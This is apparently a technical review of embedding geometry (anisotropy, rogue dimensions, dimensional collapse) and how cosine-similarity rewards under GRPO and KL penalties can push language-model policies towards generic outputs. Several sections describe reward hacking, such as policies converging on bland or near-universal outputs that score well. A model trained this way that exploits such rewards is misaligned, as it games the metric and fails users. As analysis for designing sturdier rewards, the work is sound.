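In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) found that nearly all pairs of word embeddings in a transformer translation model had positive cosines, and they proposed a cause. To predict the next word, the model takes the dot product of each word's embedding with a vector $h$ that represents the preceding text. Each training step moves the correct word's embedding towards $h$ and every other word's embedding away from it. Rare words are almost never the correct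 ones, so training pushes their embeddings away from nearly every $h$, and they end up close together.

Their proof covers the extreme case of a word that never occurs. With everything else fixed, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\left(e^{h_i\cdot w}+C_i\right)$$

where $w$ is the word's embedding, $h_1,\dots,h_M$ are the vectors for the preceding texts and the $C_i$ are constants. If some direction has a negative dot product with every $h_i$, moving $w$ further in that direction always reduces the loss, so $w$ grows without limit. Such a direction exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the $h_i$, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Gao and colleagues argue that layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers that rescales each vector, makes this very likely. They extend the argument to words that are rare but do occur, under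 additional conditions.

They also added the mean cosine between word embeddings to the training loss as a penalty. Translation between English and German improved by about one point on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference translations. Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, later proved that embeddings can still degenerate under certain conditions despite this penalty. Huang, Huang and colleagues, in *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control*, instead shaped the whole range of variances during training.

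Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, studied the vectors inside language models, which, unlike the fixed word vectors discussed above, depend on the surrounding sentence. In GPT-2, the mean cosine between random words was about 0.6 in the second to eighth layers, then rose steeply until almost any two words had a cosine near 1 in the last layer. BERT and an older model, ELMo, also had non-zero mean cosines in every layer after the input. Ethayarajh concluded that anisotropy was either inherent in the use of context or a by-product of it.

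A raw cosine means little without a baseline. If random words have a mean cosine of 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than an average random pair. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the mean cosine of random pairs from each measurement.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that a handful of coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions, accounted for most of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could measure each coordinate's average contribution over 500,000 random token pairs. If 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would account for about 0.13% of the mean cosine, but in one late layer of the language model XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99%. In XLNet's final layer, the top coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others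 averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

A coordinate that is always near 180 raises every cosine but does not necessarily change which pairs are most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore ran a second test, in which they deleted the coordinates that contributed most and checked how well cosines computed from the remaining coordinates predicted the original ones. The table gives the share of variance explained, which would be 1 if the deleted coordinates made no difference.

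| Vectors | One coordinate deleted | Three coordinates deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2, final layer | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| RoBERTa, final layer | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| BERT, final layer | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| XLNet, final layer | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates determined almost the entire similarity ranking. Setting the coordinates that dominated similarity to zero barely changed the next-word predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. The values of these coordinates depended mostly on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text.

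Subtracting the average vector improved agreement with human similarity ratings in most of the models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also had very high variance. Also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation worked better, and later layers then agreed with people about as well as middle layers did. BERTScore compares token vectors from models of this kind, and its developers had seen its agreement with human judgements of translations fall sharply when they used final layers. Timkey and van Schijndel's results suggest that the final layers still held the relevant information, but that a few coordinates had obscured it.

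### Whether language models have to be anisotropic

Researchers have not agreed on what causes rogue dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel list explanations based on word frequency, the scaling factors in layer normalisation and how models encode a token's position. Their own results pointed to particular tokens and positions. The proof by Gao and colleagues applies to the embeddings a model uses to choose its next word, so it does not directly explain the behaviour of sentence encoders, which have a different training objective.

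Machina and Mercer reported in 2024 that some transformers are not anisotropic, which contradicts the idea that the architecture or the use of context always produces anisotropy. In Parupudi's data, multilingual BERT is a partial counterexample, since it has a shared direction but no dominant coordinate. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) compared the input token embeddings of six recent language models and found GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model. Because models can differ this much, it is unsafe to assume that a new one has the same geometry as an older one.

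The amount of training data may be part of the explanation. Meyer and Buys compared 30 languages in nine recent language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In the final layer of every model, languages with less data tended to have a higher mean cosine and a lower IsoScore. The rank correlation between the amount of data and the mean cosine was −0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, but as weak as −0.25 for one Gemma model. Amharic did not fit the pattern, which they attribute to its script, used by none of the other 29 languages. If sentence encoders behave similarly, a similarity reward for a language such as Tibetan would have a narrower range of scores for separating good outputs from bad ones than the same reward for English.

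### How dimensions collapse

Work on collapsed dimensions came mostly from computer vision. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), Hua and colleagues first illustrated the problem in 2021. Many image encoders learn without labels by comparing two altered copies of each picture, for example with different crops or colours. Training pulls the embeddings of the two copies together. On its own, this would make every embedding identical, so contrastive methods also push the embeddings of different pictures apart. This does not guarantee that the embeddings spread over all the dimensions.

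Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, found that contrastive training can produce embeddings that use fewer dimensions than they have. They trained a model with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, on the ImageNet photo collection and computed the variances of its 128-number embeddings on new pictures. The variance was practically zero along a number of directions.

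They identified two causes by analysing simplified networks. In a network that only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$, training changes the weights according to

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=W\left(\Sigma_{\text{data}}-\Sigma_{\text{aug}}\right)$$

Here $\Sigma_{\text{data}}$ describes how different pictures vary, and $\Sigma_{\text{aug}}$ describes how altered copies of the same picture vary. The difference in brackets is negative along any direction in which the copies vary more than the pictures do. If it stays negative, the weights for that direction shrink exponentially towards zero, and the encoder stops responding to variation along it. For example, strong random colour changes could make an encoder insensitive to colour.

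The other cause operates even when the alterations are mild, but only in networks with more than one layer. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how strongly two successive layers pass on a given direction. Once the layers have aligned, $\sigma_1$ grows at a rate proportional to $\sigma_1\sigma_2^2$. A direction that starts weak therefore grows slowly and falls further behind the strong ones.

These derivations cover linear networks, and Jing and colleagues note that their theory does not fully explain the role of the projector, a small network that SimCLR places on top of the encoder during training and discards afterwards. With a projector, the projector's output collapses but the encoder's 2,048-number output does not. Without a projector, the encoder's output collapses too, and the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on it falls from 66.5% to 51.5%.

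This makes the choice of layer important for a similarity reward. CLIPScore, for instance, compares vectors from the final shared space, where the training loss applies, and the corresponding layer in SimCLR collapsed. Checking the variances of CLIP's vectors in the same way would show whether they collapse too. The SimCLR result doesn't establish that they do, because SimCLR learns from altered pictures rather than captions. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* reports that in later studies the amount of collapse was a good predictor of how useful an encoder's output was for other tasks.

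### When another metric beats cosine

If anisotropy undermines cosine similarity, other ways of comparing the same vectors might do better. Earlier studies tested this on a few encoders each and reached conflicting conclusions. Parupudi compared 19 metrics without adjustable parameters on 19 encoders and seven datasets. Three datasets have human ratings of how similar two sentences are, two have labels for whether the sentences are paraphrases, and two have labels for whether one sentence follows from the other. Parupudi judged each metric by the Spearman correlation between its scores and the labels, which depends only on how the pairs rank.

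Parupudi calls an encoder crowded if a single coordinate accounts for more than 1% of the total variance, and well spread otherwise. Nine encoders are crowded and ten are well spread.

| | Crowded encoders | Well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Spearman correlation of cosine with the labels | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Mean gain from the best alternative | 0.055 | 0.001 |
| Encoder–dataset combinations with a gain above 0.01 | 87% | 3% |

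Replacing cosine with another metric brings no gain on well-spread encoders. On crowded encoders, the gain is small in absolute terms but about 19% of cosine's low starting value. Choosing the best of several alternatives each time could exaggerate the benefit, but rank correlation alone gained 0.053. It replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector and correlates the ranks, so a coordinate of 180 counts only as the highest rank, however far it is above the others.

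The next best was Canberra distance, with a gain of 0.051:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{|u_i-v_i|}{|u_i|+|v_i|}$$

No coordinate can add more than 1 to this sum, so none can dominate it. Three other metrics based on absolute rather than squared differences also helped, by 0.028 to 0.039. Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine, because squaring gives large differences even more weight. Many of the remaining alternatives ranked pairs almost exactly as cosine did.

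The share of variance in the top coordinate predicted the gain well, with a rank correlation of 0.86 and a linear correlation of 0.95 over the 19 encoders. Without GPT-2, an extreme case, the linear correlation was still 0.91. Because several encoders are closely related, Parupudi also averaged them by family, and the rank correlation over the 11 families was 0.91. The mean cosine of random pairs was a weaker predictor, with a linear correlation of 0.69, and IsoScore and the participation ratio reached only about 0.55. The mean cosine can mislead because it can be high even when no coordinate dominates. In E5-large, for example, it is 0.70, yet no coordinate dominates and cosine remains the best choice.

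Parupudi checked several other explanations. Model size does not explain the pattern, since two models with about seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, gained 0.067 and 0.004. The gains were almost the same after scaling every vector to length one, so they did not come from vector length. The split also appeared within each type of task. The hardest explanation to exclude is that alternatives to cosine help wherever cosine performs poorly. The link with the top coordinate's share remained at 0.93 after controlling for cosine's quality, but only one encoder was both well spread and poor at the tasks, so the data cannot fully separate the two explanations.

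A more direct test was to remove the dominant directions and score everything again.

| Directions removed from the crowded encoders | Fall in the alternatives' advantage | Cosine's mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.324 |
| Top one | 38% | 0.364 |
| Top five | 76% | – |
| Top ten | 87% | 0.417 |
| Ten at random | 10% | – |

The random control matters because removing any ten directions might have had some effect. For GPT-2, removing the top ten reduced the alternatives' advantage from 0.148 to 0.016, while removing ten at random left it at 0.21. The dominant directions are therefore very probably the reason cosine does worse than the alternatives. Parupudi does not treat this as full proof of causation, because removing those directions also removes anything else they contain.

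Removing the directions raised crowded encoders from 0.324 to 0.417, only about a third of the way to the 0.602 of well-spread ones. The rest of the gap must have other causes, and the obvious candidate is that most of the crowded encoders were not trained to judge similarity.

Nine of the ten fine-tuned embedders in the study were well spread. People normally use these encoders for search and similarity, and most similarity rewards for text use encoders of the same general kind. Dominant directions are usually not a problem for them, and the older findings about GPT-2 and BERT do not apply to them. The exception was E5-Mistral, which was trained for similarity but remained crowded, with 2.6% of its variance in one coordinate. Multilingual BERT was well spread without such training. A designer should therefore measure the encoder's spread, which requires only a sample of embeddings, instead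 of inferring it from how the encoder was trained.

This evidence is less reassuring for rewards, for two reasons. The test data were short and mostly English, whereas a reward may have to compare long answers. The texts were also fixed, and nobody had written them to score well on the encoder. Cosine similarity can rank ordinary sentences correctly and still fail on the unusual outputs a policy finds during training.

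### When uneven embeddings are harmless or useful

Some tasks need unevenly spread embeddings, so making embeddings more even does not always improve them. For example, an encoder that perfectly separates positive reviews from negative ones may place them in two tight clusters. Nearly all the variance then lies along the line between the clusters, and the participation ratio is close to 1. These embeddings are extremely anisotropic by the usual measures, but they are ideal for classifying reviews as positive or negative.

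Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, found that current encoders adapt in this way. Prompt-based encoders receive a description of the task along with the text. The gte-Qwen2 encoder's embeddings of the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts had an average IsoScore of 0.005 with prompts for classification and 0.078 with prompts for judging similarity. Their intrinsic dimension was about 22 for classification, 11 for clustering and 38 for similarity, all far below the encoder's 3,584 coordinates.

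They also cut each embedding down to its first few coordinates to test how much of it the tasks needed. With eight coordinates, gte-Qwen2's classification score barely dropped. With two, it was 76.3, slightly above the 75.7 that E5-large scored with all 1,024 of its coordinates. Choosing coordinates at random gave much the same results. Search and similarity tasks needed more coordinates. Keeping 512 lowered gte-Qwen2's search score by about 1.5 points, and scores kept falling as fewer were kept.

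Tsukagoshi and Sasano cite two earlier studies with similar conclusions. Ait-Saada and Nadif found in 2023 that making embeddings more even does not necessarily improve clustering. Mickus and colleagues argued in 2024 that there is a trade-off between even embeddings and well-separated clusters. A reward that compares open-ended answers with a reference is more like the similarity tasks than like classification, because small differences in content matter. Low dimensionality is therefore more worrying in a reward than these classification results might suggest. With a prompt-based encoder, the wording of the prompt could also determine which differences affect the reward.

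A high mean cosine is not necessarily harmful either. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.984 for RoBERTa on a set of sentence pairs, yet the cosines had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with human ratings, so their small differences were in roughly the right order. The paper mainly studies Mamba, a language model that summarises the text so far in a running internal state. Random pairs of these states had a mean cosine of 0.9999, and a classifier trained on the raw final state to recognise grammatical sentences gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. Cosines between final states still had a correlation of 0.28 with human similarity ratings, so the states carried some information.

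Meyer and Buys list studies in which correcting the geometry during training helped and others in which it had no effect or did harm. In one of these studies, Rudman and Eickhoff (2024) got better results by making a model's vectors less evenly spread during fine-tuning. Meyer and Buys found no benefit from this in their own setting. Penalising the mean cosine slightly improved their larger models and helped more than raising IsoScore.

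Much of this disagreement makes sense if the effect of removing the dominant directions depends on the information they carry. In Parupudi's crowded encoders, that information was mostly irrelevant to the tasks, and removing it helped. In the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten directions lowered cosine's correlation with the labels by 0.014, because those directions carried some of the meaning. A designer cannot tell which case applies from the geometry alone, and so also needs labelled examples of the kind of output the reward will score.

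### Cosines that training leaves undetermined

A more basic objection to cosine similarity applies even to evenly spread embeddings. As Parupudi notes, Steck and colleagues argued in 2024 that for some linear models cosines can be arbitrary and not even unique. The problem arises when a model learns two sets of vectors and uses only the dot products between them. A recommendation system, for example, might predict a customer's interest in a film from the dot product of a customer vector and a film vector. Multiplying the first coordinate of every film vector by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every customer vector by 3 changes the cosines between films but leaves all the predictions the same.

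Two films with vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate moves them to $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, with a cosine of 0.8. Tripling the second gives $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$, with a cosine of −0.8. All three versions make identical predictions once the customer vectors are rescaled to compensate. Unless something else in the training favours one version, the data cannot determine whether the two films are similar, unrelated or opposite.

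Encoders trained on cosine similarity do not have this freedom, because rescaling a coordinate would change the cosines in the training loss. This is a good reason to prefer them for a similarity reward over vectors from a model trained on another objective. The usual contrastive loss still does not fix the absolute level of the cosines, because it compares the cosine of a matching pair with those of mismatched pairs, and adding the same amount to all of them leaves the loss unchanged. An encoder can therefore learn to rank pairs well and still give unrelated texts a cosine of 0.7, as E5-large does.

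## Why training can favour generic outputs

When the embeddings of unrelated references have fairly high cosine similarity with one another, a single output's embedding can be close to all of them. Such an embedding is generic because it contains what the references share and little that distinguishes them. Under several common forms of similarity reward, this generic output can score higher than a relevant but imperfect answer, and training then makes the generic output more probable.

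### The output with the best average score

The mean form of the reward is the dot product $e\cdot\bar r$, which is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so the best unit-length output and its score are

$$e^*=\frac{\bar r}{\|\bar r\|},\qquad e^*\cdot\bar r=\|\bar r\|$$

The squared length of $\bar r$ is the average cosine over all pairs, so the best possible score in a large set is about the square root of the average pairwise cosine. If unrelated references have an average cosine of 0.64, the generic output scores 0.80.

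The references themselves score $\bar r\cdot\bar r=0.64$ on average, 0.16 less than the generic output. If the cosines between different references average 0.64, the best score only falls from 0.82 with ten references to 0.80 with a hundred.

If all the references are equally close to the mean direction, the generic output has a cosine of 0.80 with every one of them. It is then the nearest neighbour of any reference whose cosine with every other reference is below 0.80, which makes it a hub.

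Averaging over the references can also reward a blend of very different examples. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the diagonal scored 0.71 and a copy of either reference scored 0.50. With $k$ tight clusters of references, equal in size and at right angles to one another, the blend scores $1/\sqrt k$ and a member of one cluster scores $1/k$, so four clusters give 0.50 and 0.25. Taking the maximum over the references instead reverses the order, because a member then scores 1 while the blend of two clusters still scores 0.71.

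Taking the maximum similarity does not remove the effect of a shared direction. In the example with an average cosine of 0.64, the generic output still scores 0.80, and a new answer that only moderately resembles its closest reference can score less.

### One reference per prompt

With one reference per prompt, a generic output has to compete with answers to that particular prompt. Let $\mu$ be the mean direction, scaled to length one, and suppose that every reference has a cosine of 0.8 with it. Each reference then splits, as before, into a shared part and a specific part:

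$$r=0.8\,\mu+0.6\,s$$

where $s$ has length one. Write the output in the same way, with $a$ for its shared part and $t$ for the direction of its specific part. If $c=t\cdot s$ measures how well the specific parts match, the score is

$$e\cdot r=0.8\,a+0.6\sqrt{1-a^2}\;c$$

An on-topic answer with the same shared part as the references ($a=0.8$) scores $0.64+0.36\,c$, where $c$ is its specific match. A generic output with $a=1$ scores 0.80 without matching anything specific, so the on-topic answer scores higher only if $c$ is above 0.44. At $c=0.4$, it scores 0.784.

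If the references have a shared part of $b$ instead of 0.8, the required match is $b/(1+b)$. Parupudi's measurements of random text pairs give a rough idea of $b$ for real encoders, assuming all texts have the same shared part.

| Encoder | Mean cosine of random pairs | Score of the generic output | Specific match needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
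| all-MiniLM-L12 | 0.019 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The match an answer needs to beat a generic output is always below one half, so a generic output can beat a poor answer but never a close one. References for a single task usually resemble one another more than random texts do, which raises the required match towards one half.

A policy can produce outputs that are partly generic and partly specific. At $a=0.8$, the score rises at a rate of $0.8(1-c)$ as $a$ increases, so moving towards the mean direction raises the score unless the specific match is perfect. The next table gives the best shared part for several levels of match.

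| Specific match | Score at a shared part of 0.80 | Best shared part | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.640 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 0.4 | 0.784 | 0.96 | 0.835 |
| 0.8 | 0.928 | 0.86 | 0.933 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.80 | 1.000 |

At a match of 0.4, the best output is still partly on topic, but its specific part has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.29. The less accurately a policy can predict the right answer, the more reward it gains by leaving out detail.

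The same thing happens when a prompt has many good answers and the policy cannot predict which one the reference contains. An output's expected score is then its dot product with the average of the possible references, which is the mean form again, and the best output is a blend of them. Open-ended writing should therefore be more at risk than translation, where the source text largely determines the reference.

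Raising the cosine to a power, as Plashchinsky does, can help. Suppose a committed guess matches the reference exactly 40% of the time and scores 0.64 otherwise, while a generic output always scores 0.80. The guess averages 0.784, so the generic output earns more. If the reward is the fourth power of the cosine, the guess averages 0.50 and the generic output gets 0.41. An answer that always scores 0.784 would still earn less than the generic output, because raising fixed scores to a power preserves their order.

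### Whether real text can reach the mean direction

The average of many embeddings may not be the embedding of any text. An encoder's outputs may cover only part of the sphere, and if every text has a shared part near 0.8, the policy cannot write a text with a shared part of 1. The policy also has to sample a generic output before training can make it more likely, because reinforcement learning does not usually follow the encoder's gradient towards the mean.

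An output does not have to reach the mean to benefit. One with a shared part of 0.90 and no specific match scores 0.72, the same as an on-topic answer with a specific match of 0.22. At 0.95 the score is 0.76, equal to a match of 0.33. Real texts differ in how central they are, since hubs in ordinary datasets tend to lie near the overall mean or the centre of a cluster, and researchers have found texts that score well on fixed metrics against unrelated references. How far a particular policy can move towards the mean depends on the encoder and the task, and has to be measured.

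### What GRPO cancels

A group of four answers to the same prompt shows how GRPO handles the shared direction. Three answers are on topic, with specific matches of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the fourth is the generic output.

| Output | Reward | Reward minus 0.64, divided by 0.36 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match of 0.2 | 0.712 | 0.20 | −1.44 |
| Match of 0.3 | 0.748 | 0.30 | −0.38 |
| Match of 0.4 | 0.784 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
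| Generic | 0.800 | 0.44 | 1.15 |

GRPO cancels a constant offset and a change of scale, so the advantages are the same for both versions of the reward. The generic output still has the highest advantage, because its extra reward comes from a difference between it and the other outputs, which no constant can remove.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) restates the general principle that when each output's reward depends only on that output, subtracting the group mean makes the update less noisy but leaves its expected value unchanged. Centring a similarity score therefore doesn't change what it rewards on average.

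Dividing by the standard deviation changes the expected update, according to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), because it gives prompts different weights depending on how widely their rewards vary. A multiplier shared by all the outputs for a prompt still cancels out in the division, but non-linear changes to a continuous reward, such as powers, generally still affect the update. The same is true of a baseline that differs between outputs, such as the cosine to an average embedding that Pappone and colleagues subtract, or the similar term that *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses against "generic consensus noise".

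Another possible remedy is a bonus for outputs that differ from the rest of their group. Here GRPO causes a problem of its own, because the reward now depends on the other outputs. With two outputs, the distance between them is the same for both, so subtracting the mean removes the bonus completely. Gao, Shi and colleagues prove that for a group of $K$ outputs, a symmetric pairwise bonus keeps only this share of its proper weight:

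$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

The share is one third for four outputs and three sevenths for eight. A designer can compensate by multiplying the bonus by 3 for four outputs or by 7/3 for eight, but no multiplier works for two outputs. When the bonus also depends on each output's quality, no multiplier corrects it exactly, whatever the group size.

One experiment tested the case of two outputs by training a nine-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human answers to opinion questions. Under GRPO, the model settled on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected version, which credits each output with its effect on the group's average reward, reduced the error to 0.08. The experiment used no embeddings, so a policy can lose variety even when the reward has no geometric defect.

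### How a small spread magnifies noise

The same division amplifies noise when a group's scores are close together. Suppose the encoder adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the outputs' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.03. Noise then accounts for 10% of the variance in the measured scores. If the true spread shrinks to 0.005, noise accounts for 80%, but the update is just as large. A strong shared direction makes this more likely because it compresses the differences between relevant answers.

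*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) gives the same analysis and reports that removing the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error in each prompt's update. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples the bound if everything else stays the same.

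*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation, and that DAPO, another variant, discards groups whose rewards are all equal. Cosine similarities are almost never exactly equal, so DAPO's filter would rarely discard a group whose rewards differ only by noise.

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes a form of reward hacking in image generation to this magnification. Two scoring models gave nearly identical scores to similar images. Training raised the scores, but the images became oversaturated with one model and unnaturally dark with the other. Wang, Li and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing the scores with win rates from a model that compares two images at a time. They note that shrinking the advantages would slow the drift without changing its direction. Win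 rates would not help a similarity reward if each comparison still depended on the cosines, because the generic output in the group of four would beat the other three.

Reducing the weight of a similarity reward may not help when it is one of several rewards. If every output in a group fails the main task, only the similarity reward varies, and GRPO divides its differences by the group's standard deviation. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves that the weight of the smaller reward cancels in such groups. The reward in that study scored an agent's own predictions, and training collapsed at all three weights tested, which covered a tenfold range.

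### What a KL penalty changes

The penalty that holds a policy near its starting point is usually a KL penalty, which compares the two policies' output probabilities. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy makes output $y$ more or less likely than the starting policy $\pi_0$ by an exponential factor:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

*GARDO* (2025) uses this formula to compare two outputs. For the generic output $g$ and the on-topic answer $y$ with a match of 0.4, the rewards differ by 0.016, so

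$$\frac{\pi^*(g)}{\pi^*(y)}=\frac{\pi_0(g)}{\pi_0(y)}\,e^{0.016/\beta}$$

The exponential factor is 1.17 at $\beta=0.1$, about 5 at 0.01 and about 8.9 million at 0.001. If the starting policy is 1,000 times more likely to write the on-topic answer than the generic one, the on-topic answer remains more likely at 0.01, but the generic one becomes more likely once $\beta$ falls below about 0.0023. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with a weak penalty the ideal policy often concentrates on a single high-reward region, whichever training algorithm is used.

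GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group, which makes a given penalty weaker than it looks. In the group of four, this turns the reward gap of 0.016 into an advantage gap of 0.47. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor would then be roughly 110 instead of 1.17, although this is only a guide because the spread changes during training.

A KL penalty protects against a generic output only if the starting policy rarely produces it. Language models write plenty of stock phrases, and if a bland answer is likely from the start, the penalty helps preserve it.

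*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximising expected reward, a pressure that a KL penalty only counteracts. A policy that gives only a few answers to each prompt is therefore weak evidence of a defect in the embedding space. The mean-direction argument predicts more specifically that the surviving answers will resemble one another across unrelated prompts and lie close to the average reference.

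### Evidence from training

No published study appears to have measured how the hubness of a policy's outputs changes during training. The link between embedding geometry and generic outputs is therefore an inference from experiments done for other purposes.

In an early example, *BERT as a Teacher* (Schmidt and Hofmann, 2020) trained a small network to write short sentences like those in a collection of 500,000 from books. The network had no prompts, so the whole collection served as references. The embedding part of the reward compared each generated word, in its context, with up to 100 typical uses of the same word and kept the closest match.

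The resulting sentences often followed a few templates. Direct speech appeared in 40% of the collection but in 95% of the model's outputs. A model trained only on an n-gram reward, which counts matching sequences of words, produced direct speech 99% of the time, so templates can arise without an embedding reward. It is also hard to isolate the effect of embeddings from this comparison, because the n-gram reward made up three quarters of the first model's reward.

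When Schmidt and Hofmann used the embedding reward alone, the outputs repeated punctuation and common function words. They suspected BERT embeds such tokens differently from other words. This is closer to a geometric failure, but they mention it only as their reason for mixing the embedding reward with a second reward.

Plashchinsky's sentiment task gives more direct evidence about cosine rewards. GPT-2 Large was trained to rewrite positive first-person sentences as negative ones, and its reward was the cosine similarity between its rewrite and a stronger model's. The reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell almost to zero. Plashchinsky, who also warns about generic answers, thinks the model found a family of negative rewrites that scored well and then exploited it.

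Low entropy means that the model gave nearly the same output each time it saw a given prompt, but it does not show whether different prompts got the same output. Scoring the outputs against references for other prompts would have helped to check this. The training also constrained the policy only weakly, because the KL coefficient was 0.00005 and the penalty compared successive versions of the policy, not a fixed starting point. Entropy collapsed in some tasks but stayed high when the task was to copy a text exactly, and the reward in that task reached 0.6 to 0.8.

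Li and colleagues saw generic answers after training on BERTScore. When asked to sort three AI technologies into categories, the three-billion-parameter model tended to give stock definitions instead. But a model trained on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, did the same. Li and colleagues suggest that both rewards varied too little to provide a strong signal. A narrow range does not weaken the update under GRPO, so noise within the groups seems at least as likely an explanation. The harm also depended on model size. GPT-4's grades fell sharply for the smaller model but only from 3.59 to 3.49 for the larger one, and human graders scored the larger model about the same as before, 3.23 compared with 3.21.

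The clearest case of one output for many inputs comes from a scorer that does not compare embeddings by cosine similarity. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems on several metrics, including BLEURT, a network that processes a translation and a reference together to predict a human rating. After training on BLEURT, an English–German system produced two nearly identical sentences about a hotel for 1,075 of 3,003 test inputs. Training the same system on BERTScore, which compares embeddings by cosine similarity, caused no collapse, and the COMET score of its translations rose by 4.6%. These results show that training can lead a policy to a near-universal output, but not that cosine geometry is the cause.

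A preference for typical outputs can be useful. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers to each maths problem and used a reward model to pick one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with all 512, because larger samples contained more odd answers that the reward model overrated. Penalising untypical answers raised accuracy with all 512 to 81.1%. Their method selects among finished answers and scores each one together with its prompt, so it favours answers that are typical for their own problem, which are very different from answers that would suit any problem.

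Zhang, Liu and colleagues' Tibetan experiments provide the strongest evidence that a similarity reward can work. After initial training on 5,000 examples, reinforcement learning raised the Tibetan–Chinese translation system's BLEU-4 score from 0.395 to 0.452 and its average similarity to the references from 0.559 to 0.716. BLEU-4 measures matches between word sequences of up to four words, so a drift towards generic text should have lowered the score. In headline generation, ROUGE-L also rose, from 0.220 to 0.253.

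Several choices probably helped. The encoder was trained on pairs of Chinese and Tibetan translations, contrasted with mismatched sentences, and its scores on a small test set followed degrees of similarity in meaning. The threshold matched the similarity the policy had reached after its initial training, so generic text below that level receives no reward. The check on the output language also mattered, because without it the policy often mixed Tibetan and Chinese.

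Ordinary fine-tuning on the full data still produced better translations, with a BLEU-4 score of 0.601, and a language-model judge preferred them to the similarity-trained model's by 59.2% to 33.5%. For headlines, the judge preferred the similarity-trained model by 51.2% to 35.1%. By the mean-direction argument, similarity training should have had more trouble with headlines than with translation, because a headline has many acceptable versions.

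## Unrelated texts that score well on translation and caption metrics

Researchers have found single texts that outscore real translations or human captions when used as the answer to every item in a test set. This is the most direct evidence that an output with no relevant content can beat a relevant one on an embedding-based score. But the researchers deliberately searched for these texts, and a policy in training might never produce one.

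### One sentence for a whole test set

Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) ran an early version of the experiment with older metrics in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*. They took one sentence from each dataset's training data, chosen for its high BLEU score, and submitted it as the output for every test item. On MSVD, a set of short videos with up to 41 captions each, a four-word sentence scored 30.6 BLEU, compared with 47.9 for the best captioning system of the time. The chosen sentences sometimes beat a weaker system but never the best one.

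The single sentence also scored well on BERTScore for Chinese captions of a set of videos, with 0.531 compared with 0.597 for a trained captioning system. The gap was wider on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five human captions each, at 0.373 to 0.628. A sentence chosen for its BERTScore instead of its BLEU score might have done better. CIDEr, a caption metric that gives little weight to phrases found in many references, separated the two much more clearly, with 0.07 for the single sentence on MSCOCO and 1.06 for the captioning system.

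Caglayan and colleagues also scored human captions against other people's captions of the same photograph. The human captions averaged 0.55 on BERTScore, and a captioning system's output averaged 0.61. The mean-direction argument predicts that typical outputs will outscore individual references in this way. But the gap was even larger on BLEU, which uses no embeddings (19.5 for the human captions and 30.3 for the system), so it can also arise without any embedding geometry.

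### A text that outscores a translation system on COMET

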